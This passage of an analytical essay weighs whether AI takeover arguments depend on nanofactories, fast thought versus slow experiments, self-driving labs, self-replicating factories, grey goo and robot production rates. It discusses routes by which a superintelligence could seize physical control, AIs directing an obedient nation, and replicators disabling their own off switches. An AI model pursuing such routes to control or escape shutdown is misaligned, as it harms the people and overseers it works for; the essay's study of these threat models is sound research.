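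These limits matter less to a designer who, like Drexler, leaves generous margins and chooses parts that are easy to model. A learned shortcut can also do better than a direct simulation, as AlphaFold 2 did with protein shapes. But people trust AlphaFold 2 because researchers compared its predictions with measured structures, and a new shortcut for reactions on diamond would need a similar check.

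In 2023 titotal thought machine learning could somewhat speed up a subset of quantum calculations and make some larger ones feasible. He said AI saved him time mostly through ChatGPT's help with code and bureaucratic applications. By 2026 AI was helping much more. Researchers can train a model on the results of many quantum calculations and then use it to estimate the forces between atoms far faster, which lets them simulate more atoms for longer. But the model also learns the errors in those approximate calculations. It is least reliable for arrangements of atoms unlike those it was trained on, and these include most proposed nanomachine parts.

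AI agents can now also do much of a theorist's work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from across theoretical physics, including four on the electronic structure of materials. A world expert in the right specialty could do a typical one in about a day or less. For one problem, a physicist needed about a day just to adapt a calculation from a paper they had co-written. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to write and run programs, got 49 of the 50 final answers right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without web access, it got 92 percent right.

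Earlier scores probably understated the models' ability. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts audited 202 physics questions from a well-known benchmark and found 86 of them faulty. Removing those raised one model's average score from 47 to 79 percent. In this part of science, people now have trouble checking answers as reliably as AI produces them.

Yet Chandra and colleagues found no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics that agents had made on their own. They point out that a physicist reaches a well-defined calculation only after building a theory, asking the right question about it and putting that question in a form that can be calculated. All 50 problems also have answers that follow from known methods. Applying a method faster can't show a chemist whether it describes a real surface correctly.

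### What happens when only the thinking speeds up

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with a grocery trip. Someone spends two hours riding to the shop and back on a horse, and one hour choosing the food. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes 72 minutes, so the whole thing is only two and a half times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

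speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a research project would take people nine years of thinking and one year of experiments, *p* is 0.9. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster finishes the thinking in about eight hours but still needs a year for the experiments, so it completes the project about ten times faster than people would. An AI that thinks a million times faster finishes the thinking in five minutes and also needs a year for the experiments. For this project, Yudkowsky's 2008 and 2025 figures give completion times less than a day apart.

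A tenfold speed-up would still transform the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, predicts that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of progress "into years or months". A tenfold speed-up is enough to turn decades into years, but to turn them into months, or to finish the ten-year project in a week, the AI would have to speed up the experiments as well.

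| Thinking goes faster by | Experiments go faster by | Whole project goes faster by | A ten-year project takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 (no change) | 10 | 1 year |
| 1,000,000 | 1 (no change) | 10 | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99 | 5 weeks |
| 10,000 | 100 | 917 | 4 days |

Once thinking is very fast, nearly all further gains come from the experiments. *If Anyone Builds It* lists several ways to get them. An AI could find the answer in existing data, or design one complicated experiment that answers several questions at once. It could run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel instead of one slow, reliable test, or build better instruments. It could also make a device that works whichever of its guesses is right. The supplement's example is the GPS satellites, which had one clock setting that allowed for Einstein's theory and another that didn't.

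The supplement also cites the Human Genome Project, which was due to take fifteen years and took thirteen. Most of the mapping happened in the last two years, after the researchers had improved their methods and equipment. This is good evidence that experimental work can become many times faster partway through a project, but it also shows that the improvements take time.

Running experiments side by side saves time only if they don't depend on one another. A hundred one-week tests take almost two years in sequence, but only a week if a hundred laboratories do them all at once. If the tests come in ten rounds, each planned from the results of the one before, they take at least ten weeks however many laboratories there are. Most routes to a nanofactory involve many such rounds, because each generation of machines has to build the next before anyone can test it.

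Good reasoning can reduce the number of rounds of experiments, either by making the first designs more accurate or by producing enough different designs that one of them works. Anthropic's protein project took the second approach, which worked for every target but one. The only way to make progress on that target is to learn why the designs failed and try again.

Nobody knows the real value of *p* for molecular manufacturing. Practical problems delayed the Nottingham experiments on diamond, so thinking was probably much less than 90 percent of the work there. If thinking is half the work, even infinitely fast thought would at most double the pace, unless it also changed how people did the experiments.

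### Laboratories that run themselves

Robots could remove one source of delay, which is waiting for people. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes self-driving laboratories, which combine automated equipment with software that uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. The equipment runs the experiment, the software analyses the data, and the cycle repeats. In some laboratories, language-model agents now help operate the equipment and write the protocols.

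The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, one of the best-known automated laboratories, mixes and heats powders to make new inorganic materials. In 17 days of continuous work in 2023, it tried to make 58 compounds, and its team reported success with 41. *AEGIS* (2026) cites this rate as a reminder that an experiment can fail even when the robot runs. Other chemists then disputed whether the software had identified the products correctly. According to *AI for Science in Space* (2026), people also still had to clean and restock the equipment and deal with hardware faults.

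Working out why an experiment failed is often harder than running it. The robot may have done everything properly and shown that the recipe doesn't work, which is a useful result, or it may have taken a bad measurement or dropped the sample. *AI for Science in Space* warns that software will learn the wrong lesson if it gives all of these outcomes the same low score. Some robot errors don't appear in the log, and *AEGIS* describes how the resulting false data distort every later choice. titotal made a similar point about human laboratories in 2023, joking that no AI could yet figure out that "your idiot labmate Bob" was contaminating the samples.

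*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), a review of laboratories that study soft materials such as gels, found that they seldom fail because the software picked a slightly worse experiment than it could have. More often an instrument drifts, a chemical gets old, a dispenser clogs, or the software selects a mixture that separates before anyone can use it. This weakens the idea that cleverer choices alone would remove the delay. A superintelligence would presumably foresee more of these faults and diagnose them faster, but it would still need a person or machine to repair the equipment.

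Laboratory robots are getting better at handling faults. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a laboratory run by AI agents that restarts itself after most unexpected faults, because a lost connection or a slow sensor usually recovers after a restart. It doesn't restart for faults that would recur, such as an impossible recipe, and its designers limited how much it can do on its own. Physical mistakes are harder to fix. *LabRobFail* (2026) notes that a household robot can often undo an error, whereas a chemistry robot may have started an irreversible reaction. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) calls the physical autonomy of such laboratories limited and recommends that people oversee risky steps.

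### How titotal and Kokotajlo disagreed

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who then worked at OpenAI, replied under *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* that titotal's estimate missed the main question because it assumed the current rate of research. He agreed that ordinary human science probably wouldn't produce such nanobots in our lifetimes, but asked whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years or less. If they needed ten years, he thought, they would probably have better ways of taking over.

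| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A diamondoid nanofactory is possible in principle | About 80% | 0–10% |
| A self-replicator better than today's organisms is possible, in any material | 95% | Above 95% |
| A million superintelligences could build something like a nanofactory within a few years | About 50% | Probably not |

The two men had different machines in mind when they discussed the second claim, so they agree less than they seem to. Kokotajlo meant something dramatically more impressive and easier to program than ordinary life, while titotal meant anything more impressive than bacteria and viruses, and said he had no idea how much better than that a machine could be. Their large disagreement about diamondoid matters less than it seems to, because Kokotajlo gave a nanofactory made of it only about a 5 percent chance. He expected the AIs to use another material that was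 good enough.

Kokotajlo also asked whether a galactic empire of superintelligences could build the machine in a million years, and both men thought it almost certainly could if physics allowed it. They disagreed about how much experimental work the problem needs and how fast AIs on Earth could do it. Kokotajlo expected a million superintelligences to come up with brilliant ideas easily, and was unsure whether computing power or experimental data would hold them back. Nobody knows how much more research the problem needs, so his guesses spanned many powers of ten. He thought the AIs could do so much more research than humanity had done that it might well be enough.

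titotal thought that experiments would be the bottleneck, and that the AIs would have no quick way around it. If they hired people to do the laboratory work, it would go at human speed. If they wanted an automated laboratory, people would have to build it first, and that would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo answered that the people would only be following instructions, so the work needn't go at a human pace. With an obedient nation to help them, he thought, the AIs might have a specialised laboratory in less than a year, or in a couple of years at most.

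titotal doubted the obedient nation too. He expected some of its people to warn the rest of the world, and he didn't think that a million AIs with different goals would all cooperate. He also asked why AIs with that much control over people would need nanotechnology. Kokotajlo said he had never assumed that they would work in secret.

At the end of the exchange, Kokotajlo said that titotal's kind of reasoning, applied in 1600, would have ruled out cars and flying machines. titotal replied that he had never called nanotechnology impossible, and that anyone who said in 1600 that flying machines were at least a century away would have been right. Kokotajlo thought a person in 1600 would have said 5,000 years, judging by the slow progress of their own time.

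Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his 50 percent, and suspected that titotal's numbers were no better. The physics results since then suggest that expert calculation is becoming very easy to obtain, as Kokotajlo expected, while the self-driving laboratories still run into the practical trouble titotal described. But these laboratories use present-day AI and small budgets, so their results are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do with the resources of a country.

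### Delays set by nature and delays set by law

Drug testing can be slow even when AI does much of the design. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received its drug rentosertib in a Phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing before a company applies for approval. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and the company calls the trial the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

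According to CFi.CN's *英矽智能rentosertib三期启动 全球首创AI药加速落地* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, patients take rentosertib once a day for 52 weeks, between a quarter and a third of the expected wait. The treatment period is this long mostly because these patients' lungs get worse over months and years, so it takes a long time to see whether a drug is slowing the damage. Doctors can treat hundreds of patients at once, but that doesn't make the disease progress any faster.

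The law accounts for other parts of the wait. A regulator has to review the results and decides how much proof to require, so a different regulator might accept a shorter trial. Some of the wait is logistical, because the company has to find enough patients with an uncommon disease and hospitals to treat them. Better planning could shorten that part.

An AI that ignored the law could skip regulatory review of a new drug, but it would still have to wait for a trial to show whether the drug worked. It could do without the trial only if it could predict the drug's effect on the human body well enough, which nobody can do yet for a new drug.

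However, rentosertib is a poor guide to how long a nanomachine would take to test. Molecules react in tiny fractions of a second, so checking whether a molecular gear turns would not require a year of observation. Regulators would do little to slow a hostile AI, except where they made equipment or materials harder to get. Most of the delay in molecular experiments comes from preparing samples, repairing tools and making the next batch of parts. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly say that these are engineering problems, which a superintelligence should be good at solving. But it would have to start with existing laboratories, and until it had built better ones, its experiments would run at about the speed of ours.

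## How fast machines could build copies of themselves

A single molecular machine or robot factory would give an AI very little power. Takeover stories that rely on such machines assume that the first one makes more, and that there are soon enough of them to matter. If each machine produces copies at a steady rate, their number after a time *t* is

*N* = *N*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>

Here *N*<sub>0</sub> is the number at the start and *T* is the doubling time.

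Ten doublings multiply an industry's size by 1,024, so growing a thousandfold takes about ten years if the doubling time is one year and about fifty if it is five. The size of the first batch matters much less, because starting with twice as many machines saves only one doubling. Most of the growth comes late, with the industry at only about 3 percent of its final size after five of the ten doublings.

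In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a replicator that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be about 68 billion replicators, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. He pointed out that the bottle of chemicals they were growing in would run dry long before then.

### What stops the doubling

Real populations stop doubling when they run short of something, often a minor ingredient. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) compared published designs for diamond-like machines with the make-up of living things and rock, and found that waiting for enough sulfur could make copying up to 41 times slower. He also noted that a population that can grow only at its edges never doubles at a steady rate. If the edge moves outwards at a constant speed, the area covered grows with the square of the time, which is far slower than steady doubling.

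Energy sets another limit. In 2008, Yudkowsky suggested growth of twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, which would take about 66 doublings, or one roughly every two and a half hours. If the economy's energy use rose in proportion, it would reach several million times the Sun's output.

Incomplete closure can end exponential growth much earlier. Suppose a 100-ton factory can make 96 percent of its own mass and has to import the other 4 tons for each copy. Ten doublings from one factory would add 1,023 more and require about 4,000 tons of imports. If the supplier can ship only 40 tons a year, the factories can add only ten copies a year, however quickly each one could copy itself.

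Machines also wear out, and their owners will eventually want them to make something other than more machines. Freitas and Merkle note that most calculations of exponential growth leave this out and treat the replicators as immortal.

### Grey goo

Runaway replicators are known as "grey goo", though they need not be grey or gooey. Drexler explained in 1986 that the name emphasises how machines able to wipe out life might be "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass". He concluded that people could not risk certain kinds of accident with replicating assemblers.

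Freitas's paper was an early attempt to calculate how fast self-copying machines could consume the world's living matter. He imagined a machine of about 70 million atoms that could build a copy of itself in about 100 seconds. With no limits on energy, heat or travel, the descendants of one such machine could convert all living matter into more machines in about two hours.

The heat released makes this impossible for the machines he thought most likely. Following Drexler, he assumed that making a kilogram of new machinery would release about 100 megajoules, some five times as much as burning a kilogram of wood. If the machines worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need about 20 months, roughly 7,000 times as long as the two-hour figure, even though each machine would be just as capable. Even if the Earth's surface became as hot as boiling water, the last doubling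 alone would take about 12 days.

Freitas concluded that people watching for such replicators could detect them early in every scenario he examined, and he recommended constant monitoring. He also thought the machines were highly unlikely to arise by accident, because they would have to digest every kind of living matter and designing them would take a long, deliberate effort.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the paper for a much faster disaster, in which solar-powered replicators darken the whole sky and use up all living matter within three days. This combines two separate calculations by Freitas. He calculated that airborne machines would take about two days to block the sunlight. By then they would be shading one another, so their numbers would stop growing exponentially, and they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.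 His 20-month figure is for machines that consume living things.

Yudkowsky and Soares also make a better point, about an assumption Freitas borrowed from *Nanosystems* that a single radiation strike would disable a machine. Freitas thought he had calculated the fastest possible speed, but under this assumption his machines needed heavy shielding, which took time to build. Drexler had made the assumption to be cautious, because a design that works when radiation is that damaging will also work when it isn't. A cautious estimate of the maximum speed would instead assume that the machines are tough. Because Freitas combined both kinds of caution, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that his estimate is neither a clear upper bound nor a clear lower bound.

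They suggest that the real limit might be three hours or thirty days, but almost surely not three years. The shorter times look doubtful. Given the waste heat Freitas expected, machines fuelled by living matter would heat the Earth's surface to about the boiling point of water even if they took thirty days. Three hours would require machines far more efficient than any he knew how to design.

By 2004 Drexler was arguing that molecular manufacturing didn't need free-living replicators. That year he and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in *Nanotechnology*, proposing nanofactories that could not move about, live off natural materials or mutate. Such a factory could still make the parts for another one, so production could grow exponentially as long as people supplied power and purified chemicals. The factory would be safe because it was deliberately designed to depend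 on those supplies. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler wrote that non-self-replicating systems were also simpler and more efficient, and complained that talk of grey goo had distracted people from serious issues such as strategic competition.

This is a good answer to the fear of an industrial accident, because manufacturers would have no reason to build the dangerous kind of machine, but a hostile AI might have one. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone with advanced nanotechnology could, with great difficulty, build free-living replicators, and they wanted a ban on anything resembling them.

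Biologists now have a similar worry about something closer to existing science. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could spread and do irreversible harm. These hypothetical organisms would be made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and nobody can make one yet. The scientists recommended that nobody create them without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Mirror bacteria would not need diamond parts or a nanofactory, so the doubts about mechanosynthesis don't apply to them.

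### A self-copying factory on the Moon

Self-copying machines can be large, and large ones avoid most of the disputes about chemistry. In 1979 a NASA working group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group calculated that 100 tons of machinery would take 6,000 years if it only made solar cells, but less than 20 if it could also copy itself. Increasing the machinery 6,000-fold takes between 12 and 13 doublings, so machinery that doubled every year would finish several years before the 20 were up.

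NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, liked the idea and thought the agency could develop the technology in about a decade. But the leaders of its 1980 summer study on automation decided to avoid fully self-replicating systems because the subject was too controversial. Frosch visited in the third week and insisted that someone work on it, and four participants, including Freitas, formed a separate team.

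NASA's report on the study, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), gives the first, or "seed", factory a mass of 100 tons and a copying time of one year. The team chose the copying time, rather than deriving it from a tested design, and then checked whether the machinery could meet it. An appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, assumes an average part weighs 100 grams, so the seed has about a million parts. To copy them all in a year, a casting robot would have to prepare a mould for one part about every 30 seconds. The team thought this was feasible because most parts would be simple.

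They were less able to show closure, meaning that the factory could make all of its own parts in the right quantities. To prove it, they would have had to list every part, down to the screws and springs, and show that the factory could make enough of each. They estimated that this would probably take tens of thousands of hours even for a very simple system. Instead, they used a general list of common machine parts and argued that four basic processes, such as casting and laser cutting, could make most of them. That is plausible for bolts and pipes. A separate study of microchips estimated that the equipment for making them would weigh about 7 tons.

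Another part of the report, NASA's *Realization*, says that complete closure is achievable in principle but that partial closure may be more practical in the near term. NASA's new leadership declined to fund the plan.

A later proposal, *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, starts from partial closure. People would operate the first machines by remote control, and the lunar industry would gradually make more of what it needed. The plan requires 12 tonnes of equipment from Earth over about 20 years. By the end, there would be between 156 and 40,000 tonnes of equipment on the Moon. The high figure is eight doublings above the low one, so the result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate.

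The 1980 team also considered whether people could lose control of the machines. They expected a large factory to be fairly easy to stop because people could switch off its central power plant. They worried more about machines of between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes, since a big population of these might be almost impossible to control. Machines that neglected their assigned work to make more copies of themselves might also soon outnumber the others. The team thought that to find and disable its own off switch, a machine would need, among other things, to be able to inspect itself and write its own programs. They called for urgent research on whether those abilities would be enough.

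### An economy that builds its own workers

*Realization* observes that industrial societies are already very large replicating systems. Their factories, mines and power stations produce everything needed to build more of the same, except the workers, who take about two decades to raise and train. Several writers have recently asked how fast an economy could grow if machines did the work instead.

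In *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 paper for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with existing physical technology the robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, nanotechnology might cut the doubling time to days or weeks. They based this estimate partly on how fast living things reproduce and partly on how costs fall as an industry gains experience.

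Readers thought some of these estimates were too low. One asked why evolution should set the speed limit, since nobody would expect a cheetah to be as fast as any possible robot. The objection is fair in principle, but although people have built machines that outrun cheetahs, they haven't built any that copy themselves as well as algae do. David Manheim argued that Davidson and Hadshar assumed workers' skill is normally distributed. If the best workers are many times better than average, having AI direct workers could raise output by more than Davidson and Hadshar expected.

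"AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells a similar story with dates. AI companies convert car factories to make robots, and by the middle of 2028 special economic zones are producing about a million robots a month. The zones' economy doubles in less than a year. "AI 2027" supports this growth rate by noting that a large car factory makes its own weight in cars in under a year. The comparison is very rough, because a tonne of car is easier to make than a tonne of precision machinery and other factories supply most of the car's parts.

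Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has made the most careful estimate. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, so it includes the suppliers that a comparison of factories and cars leaves out. In the simplest case, a single industry has $100 of equipment that makes $150 of goods a year. If $80 of that goes on materials and repairs, $70 is left to build more equipment, so the industry can grow by 70 percent a year, doubling about once a year. With many industries, the limit is the fastest rate at which all of them can grow together without any running short of supplies. John von Neumann, who also worked out the logic of self-copying machines, showed how to calculate this rate.

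In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) applied this method to 402 American industries, using tables from 2017. He assumed that AI and robots do all the work and that nobody invents anything new. Physical output could then double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small share of total output. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he allowed for methods better suited to fast growth, such as cheaper, less durable equipment, and found that output could double in four to eight months.

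| Estimate | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar factory | 1 year | 10 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar, robot factories | About 1 year | About 10 years |
| Binder, 2017 methods | 1 to 2 years | 10 to 20 years |
| Binder, faster methods | 4 to 8 months | 3 to 7 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar, nanotechnology | Days or weeks | Weeks to months |

An economy can grow this fast only if it reinvests nearly all its output. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder calculates that if they consumed half of the automated economy's output, it would double every 20 months. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would also grow more slowly. At today's costs, its doubling time would be closer to two years than one. Binder doesn't expect a shortage of minerals to stop growth, since mining is only about 1 percent of output and could become much more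 expensive without slowing the rest of the economy much.

Growth would also start slowly, because today's economy makes many consumer goods but few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first. Electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in another two.

Binder's answer to the problem of closure is that a few missing abilities would delay growth without preventing it. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. A thousandfold increase would require machines to do all but one task in a thousand, so the last few tasks matter a lot in the long run, but Binder expects AI to have learned them by then.

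The main weakness of the estimate is its starting point. Binder assumes an AI that can do whatever a person can do, including physical work through robots, and he says current systems are not close to this. He also assumes that owners can and do reinvest on a huge scale. Someone who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". That seems right. The input-output tables are good evidence that factories and raw materials don't limit growth to a few percent a year, but they don't show when robots will be able to do the work.

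### Robot production in 2025 and 2026

Robot makers are far from such growth, except in the newest and smallest part of the industry. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates robot production.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
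| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years |

These doubling times measure how fast people are expanding production, not how fast machines could copy themselves. The six-month figure for humanoids is also misleading, because it's much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from half a million to a million. Customers mostly buy humanoids for research or publicity, since few humanoids can do much useful work. Robotic arms, which do a great deal of useful work, have a doubling time of eight years.

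Denain and Rivière then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to replace most manual workers. In past emergencies, such as the Second World War, yearly growth in the output of complicated goods rose sharply and stayed high for years. American fighter aircraft production went from growing 25 percent a year to nearly tripling each year. Even so, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

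If the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Five to ten million is plausible, and more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Ten doublings in five years, about a thousandfold increase on 2025, would mean 16 million a year, which is at the very edge of what they consider possible even with enormous demand and plenty of money. They assumed that people would be in charge and left out robots that build robots, which they expect to speed up production after the first few waves.

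Part of the delay is construction. A new factory can take as little as six to nine months in China, where Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight, but usually takes more than two years in the West. Converting a car plant is quicker, at six to ten months. Such delays matter more the faster an industry is trying to grow, because equipment sits unfinished while the rest could have been doubling. In a simple model, if an industry would grow at a rate *r* without delays, and new equipment takes a time *L* to start work, the actual rate *g* satisfies

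*g* = *r* × e<sup>−*gL*</sup>

If factories take a year to build, a doubling time of one year becomes about 19 months, and a doubling time of four months becomes nearly ten months. To grow much faster than Binder's basic estimate, an AI would therefore have to build factories much faster than anyone does now.

The supply of components also adds to the delay. There are plenty of cameras, batteries and bearings, but each humanoid also needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's entire supply of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. They expect production to grow tenfold or more if demand is high enough, since reducers require far less precision than chips.

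Chips are harder to replace. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, and it relies on specialised suppliers in several countries. Mineral shortages can also occur long before the world runs out of the minerals. In April 2025, after China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, Elon Musk said the restrictions had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot. Binder's tables record how much of each product an industry uses, but they don't show that a single country or company can cut off the supply.

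Robots already do some of the work of making robots. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, has for decades used its own robotic arms to help build new ones. But people still do much of the rest. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take 40,000 construction workers and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the factories. The factory staffing estimate assumes that robot factories will need about as many people as battery or car plants. Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people in its 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory, and with that many workers per square foot, the factories would need nearly 800,000 people. These figures exclude the people who mine the metal, make the chips or drive the lorries.

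Robin Hanson made a broader version of this point in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. A modern economy grows through trade among huge numbers of specialised firms, and Hanson doubted that one local project could make enough of its own inputs to outgrow everyone else. Nothing since then has made local manufacturing look much easier. A company making robots in 2026 still buys its gears, magnets and chips from other companies, often in other countries.

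Binder's estimate largely avoids Hanson's objection because it is for a whole economy copying itself, including its mines and power stations. But that is very different from a small hidden factory. An AI that relied on this kind of growth would have to control a large part of an industrial economy, or have the cooperation of the people who own it, for years while others could see what it was building.

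## Whether the risk argument depends on any of these mechanisms

The doubts about nanofactories matter much only if the case for risk depends on nanofactories. One way to find out is to list the argument's premises, as several readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* have done, and see which, if any, require nanofactories.

### Where the mechanisms fit

The legal philosopher John Danaher gives a good short version of the risk argument in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). It has three premises. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage by being first. Almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence needn't be benevolent. Whatever its goal, it would probably try to acquire resources, possibly including ones that people need to survive.

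The philosopher Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, mapped the same argument as claims that support or attack one another. Where Danaher refers to a strategic advantage, Betz uses the premise "Superpower", that a superintelligence has "the cognitive and physical means" to take control of any resources on Earth. He also includes the claim that people may well create a superintelligence this century.

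Put together, and in plainer words, the premises are:

1. Capability: AI becomes far more capable than people.
2. Conflict: its aims may conflict with ours.
3. Control: it can gain control of the physical resources people depend on, even if they resist.

Nanomachines, mail-order proteins and self-copying factories all support the control premise. Proving that nanofactories are impossible would not show whether AI will outthink people or what it will want. Betz's map supports the arrival of superintelligence with two further claims, that there are several technological paths to it and that intelligent systems can help to improve themselves. For "Superpower" it gives only a reference to a chapter of Bostrom's book, without the kind of supporting claim that a mechanism would provide.

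The mechanisms are connected to the conflict premise in one way. An AI that needs people to run its power stations has a reason not to harm them, whatever its final goal, so how soon it could manage without them affects when a conflict of aims becomes dangerous.

Bostrom concludes that the outcome could easily be one in which "humanity quickly becomes extinct", but none of his three premises is about speed. All three could be true of an AI that took a century to gain control. The claim that extinction would be quick needs separate support, and in the early writing much of it came from nanotechnology.

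Danaher's version also assumes that one superintelligence gets far ahead of everyone else. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, another reconstruction, similarly assumes that some superintelligent agent is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith's argument doesn't need this assumption. Bostrom's version would therefore be weakened more than Carlsmith's if no technology can give a single AI an overwhelming lead.

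### Three kinds of dependence

An argument can depend on a mechanism in at least three ways. The dependence is logical if one of the argument's premises would be false without the mechanism. It is evidential if the premise could still be true but would be less likely. Sometimes only the details depend on the mechanism, such as whether a takeover would be fast or secret, whether a single AI could manage it, and whether everyone would die.

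| Mechanism | Could an AI gain control without it? | Does doubt about it make control less likely? | Details that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing | Yes | Yes, mostly for people who had few other routes in mind | Takeover in about a week, from a small hidden site, by one AI |
| Free-living replicators | Yes | Slightly | Everyone dying at the same moment |
| Designed proteins as a first step | Yes | Slightly | Starting in secret with equipment that already exists |
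| Fast thought that replaces most experiments | Yes | Yes, for every route that needs new technology | Speed, and how far one AI could get ahead |
| Self-copying robot industry | Yes, if people keep working | Yes, for control that doesn't rely on people | An AI outlasting humanity without nanotechnology |

Every answer in the second column is yes because of the ordinary means of takeover that Christiano, Karnofsky and Carlsmith describe. None of the three has shown that a takeover by those means would succeed, but proving nanofactories impossible would not rule one out.

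Extinction is different. Someone who crossed out every row of the table would be left with an AI that might control people but couldn't replace them. So an AI that wanted to outlive humanity would need at least one way of making and repairing things without human help, although no particular way is essential. (An AI that didn't care about surviving wouldn't face this problem.)

Of these mechanisms, fast thought probably matters most, though it gets much less attention than diamond. If a superintelligence still had to wait for long rounds of experiments, it would be slow to develop nanomachines, better robots and anything else not yet invented.

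### Whether a refuted example should count

When a critic finds a flaw in one mechanism, defenders of the risk argument tend to reply that a superintelligence would find something else. They often compare it to a strong chess program. A beginner can't predict the program's moves but can be sure of losing, and ruling out one particular checkmate doesn't help because the program will find another.

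This is a fair point about prediction, but people are sure the chess program will win because they have seen such programs win many games. Nobody has watched a superintelligence try to take over a planet, and nobody knows how many ways of succeeding the physical world allows. Ernest Davis made this point with his question about the elephant and the mouse.

Critics can reply that if nanotechnology is always the answer to "how would it do that?", then the risk argument should be weaker if nanotechnology turns out not to work. They are right as a matter of probability, because anyone who would become more confident in the risk argument on learning that a nanofactory worked must become less confident on learning that it can't. Yudkowsky treats AlphaFold 2 as a success for his side, so he should also accept failures further along the same route as evidence against it.

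The real question is how much they should count. The numbers in the next two examples are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. Suppose that an AI needs at least one workable route to control, that nanotechnology has a 30 percent chance of being one, and that there is an independent chance *q* that at least one of the other routes works. The chance of control is then

1 − 0.7 × (1 − *q*)

and if nanotechnology fails, it drops to *q*.

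| Chance that another route works | Chance of control before nanotechnology fails | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 80% |
| 5% | 34% | 5% |

Losing nanotechnology as a mechanism makes little difference to a person in the top row, but a person in the bottom row has to give up most of their confidence because nearly all of it came from nanotechnology.

Both rows assume that if one route fails, the others are still just as likely to work, which may not be true. Suppose there are five routes and two kinds of world. In one, intelligence easily turns into physical power and each route has a 50 percent chance of working. In the other this is hard, and each route has a 5 percent chance. If both worlds seem equally likely, there is about a 60 percent chance that at least one route works.

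Removing one route and changing nothing else would lower the chance that some route works to 56 percent. But a failure is also evidence that we live in the harder world. The probability of that world rises from 50 to 66 percent, which brings the chance that some route works down to 44 percent. After three failures, it is 18 percent. The argument that "it would find something else" therefore becomes less convincing with each failure, unless the failures have unrelated causes.

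Whether one mechanism's failure casts doubt on the others depends on why it failed. The Nottingham team's trouble with diamond is no reason to think that hacking or bribery would fail too. But if nanotechnology turns out to be slow because it needs so many rounds of experiments, every route that starts with an invention would have the same problem, while routes that use existing tools would not.

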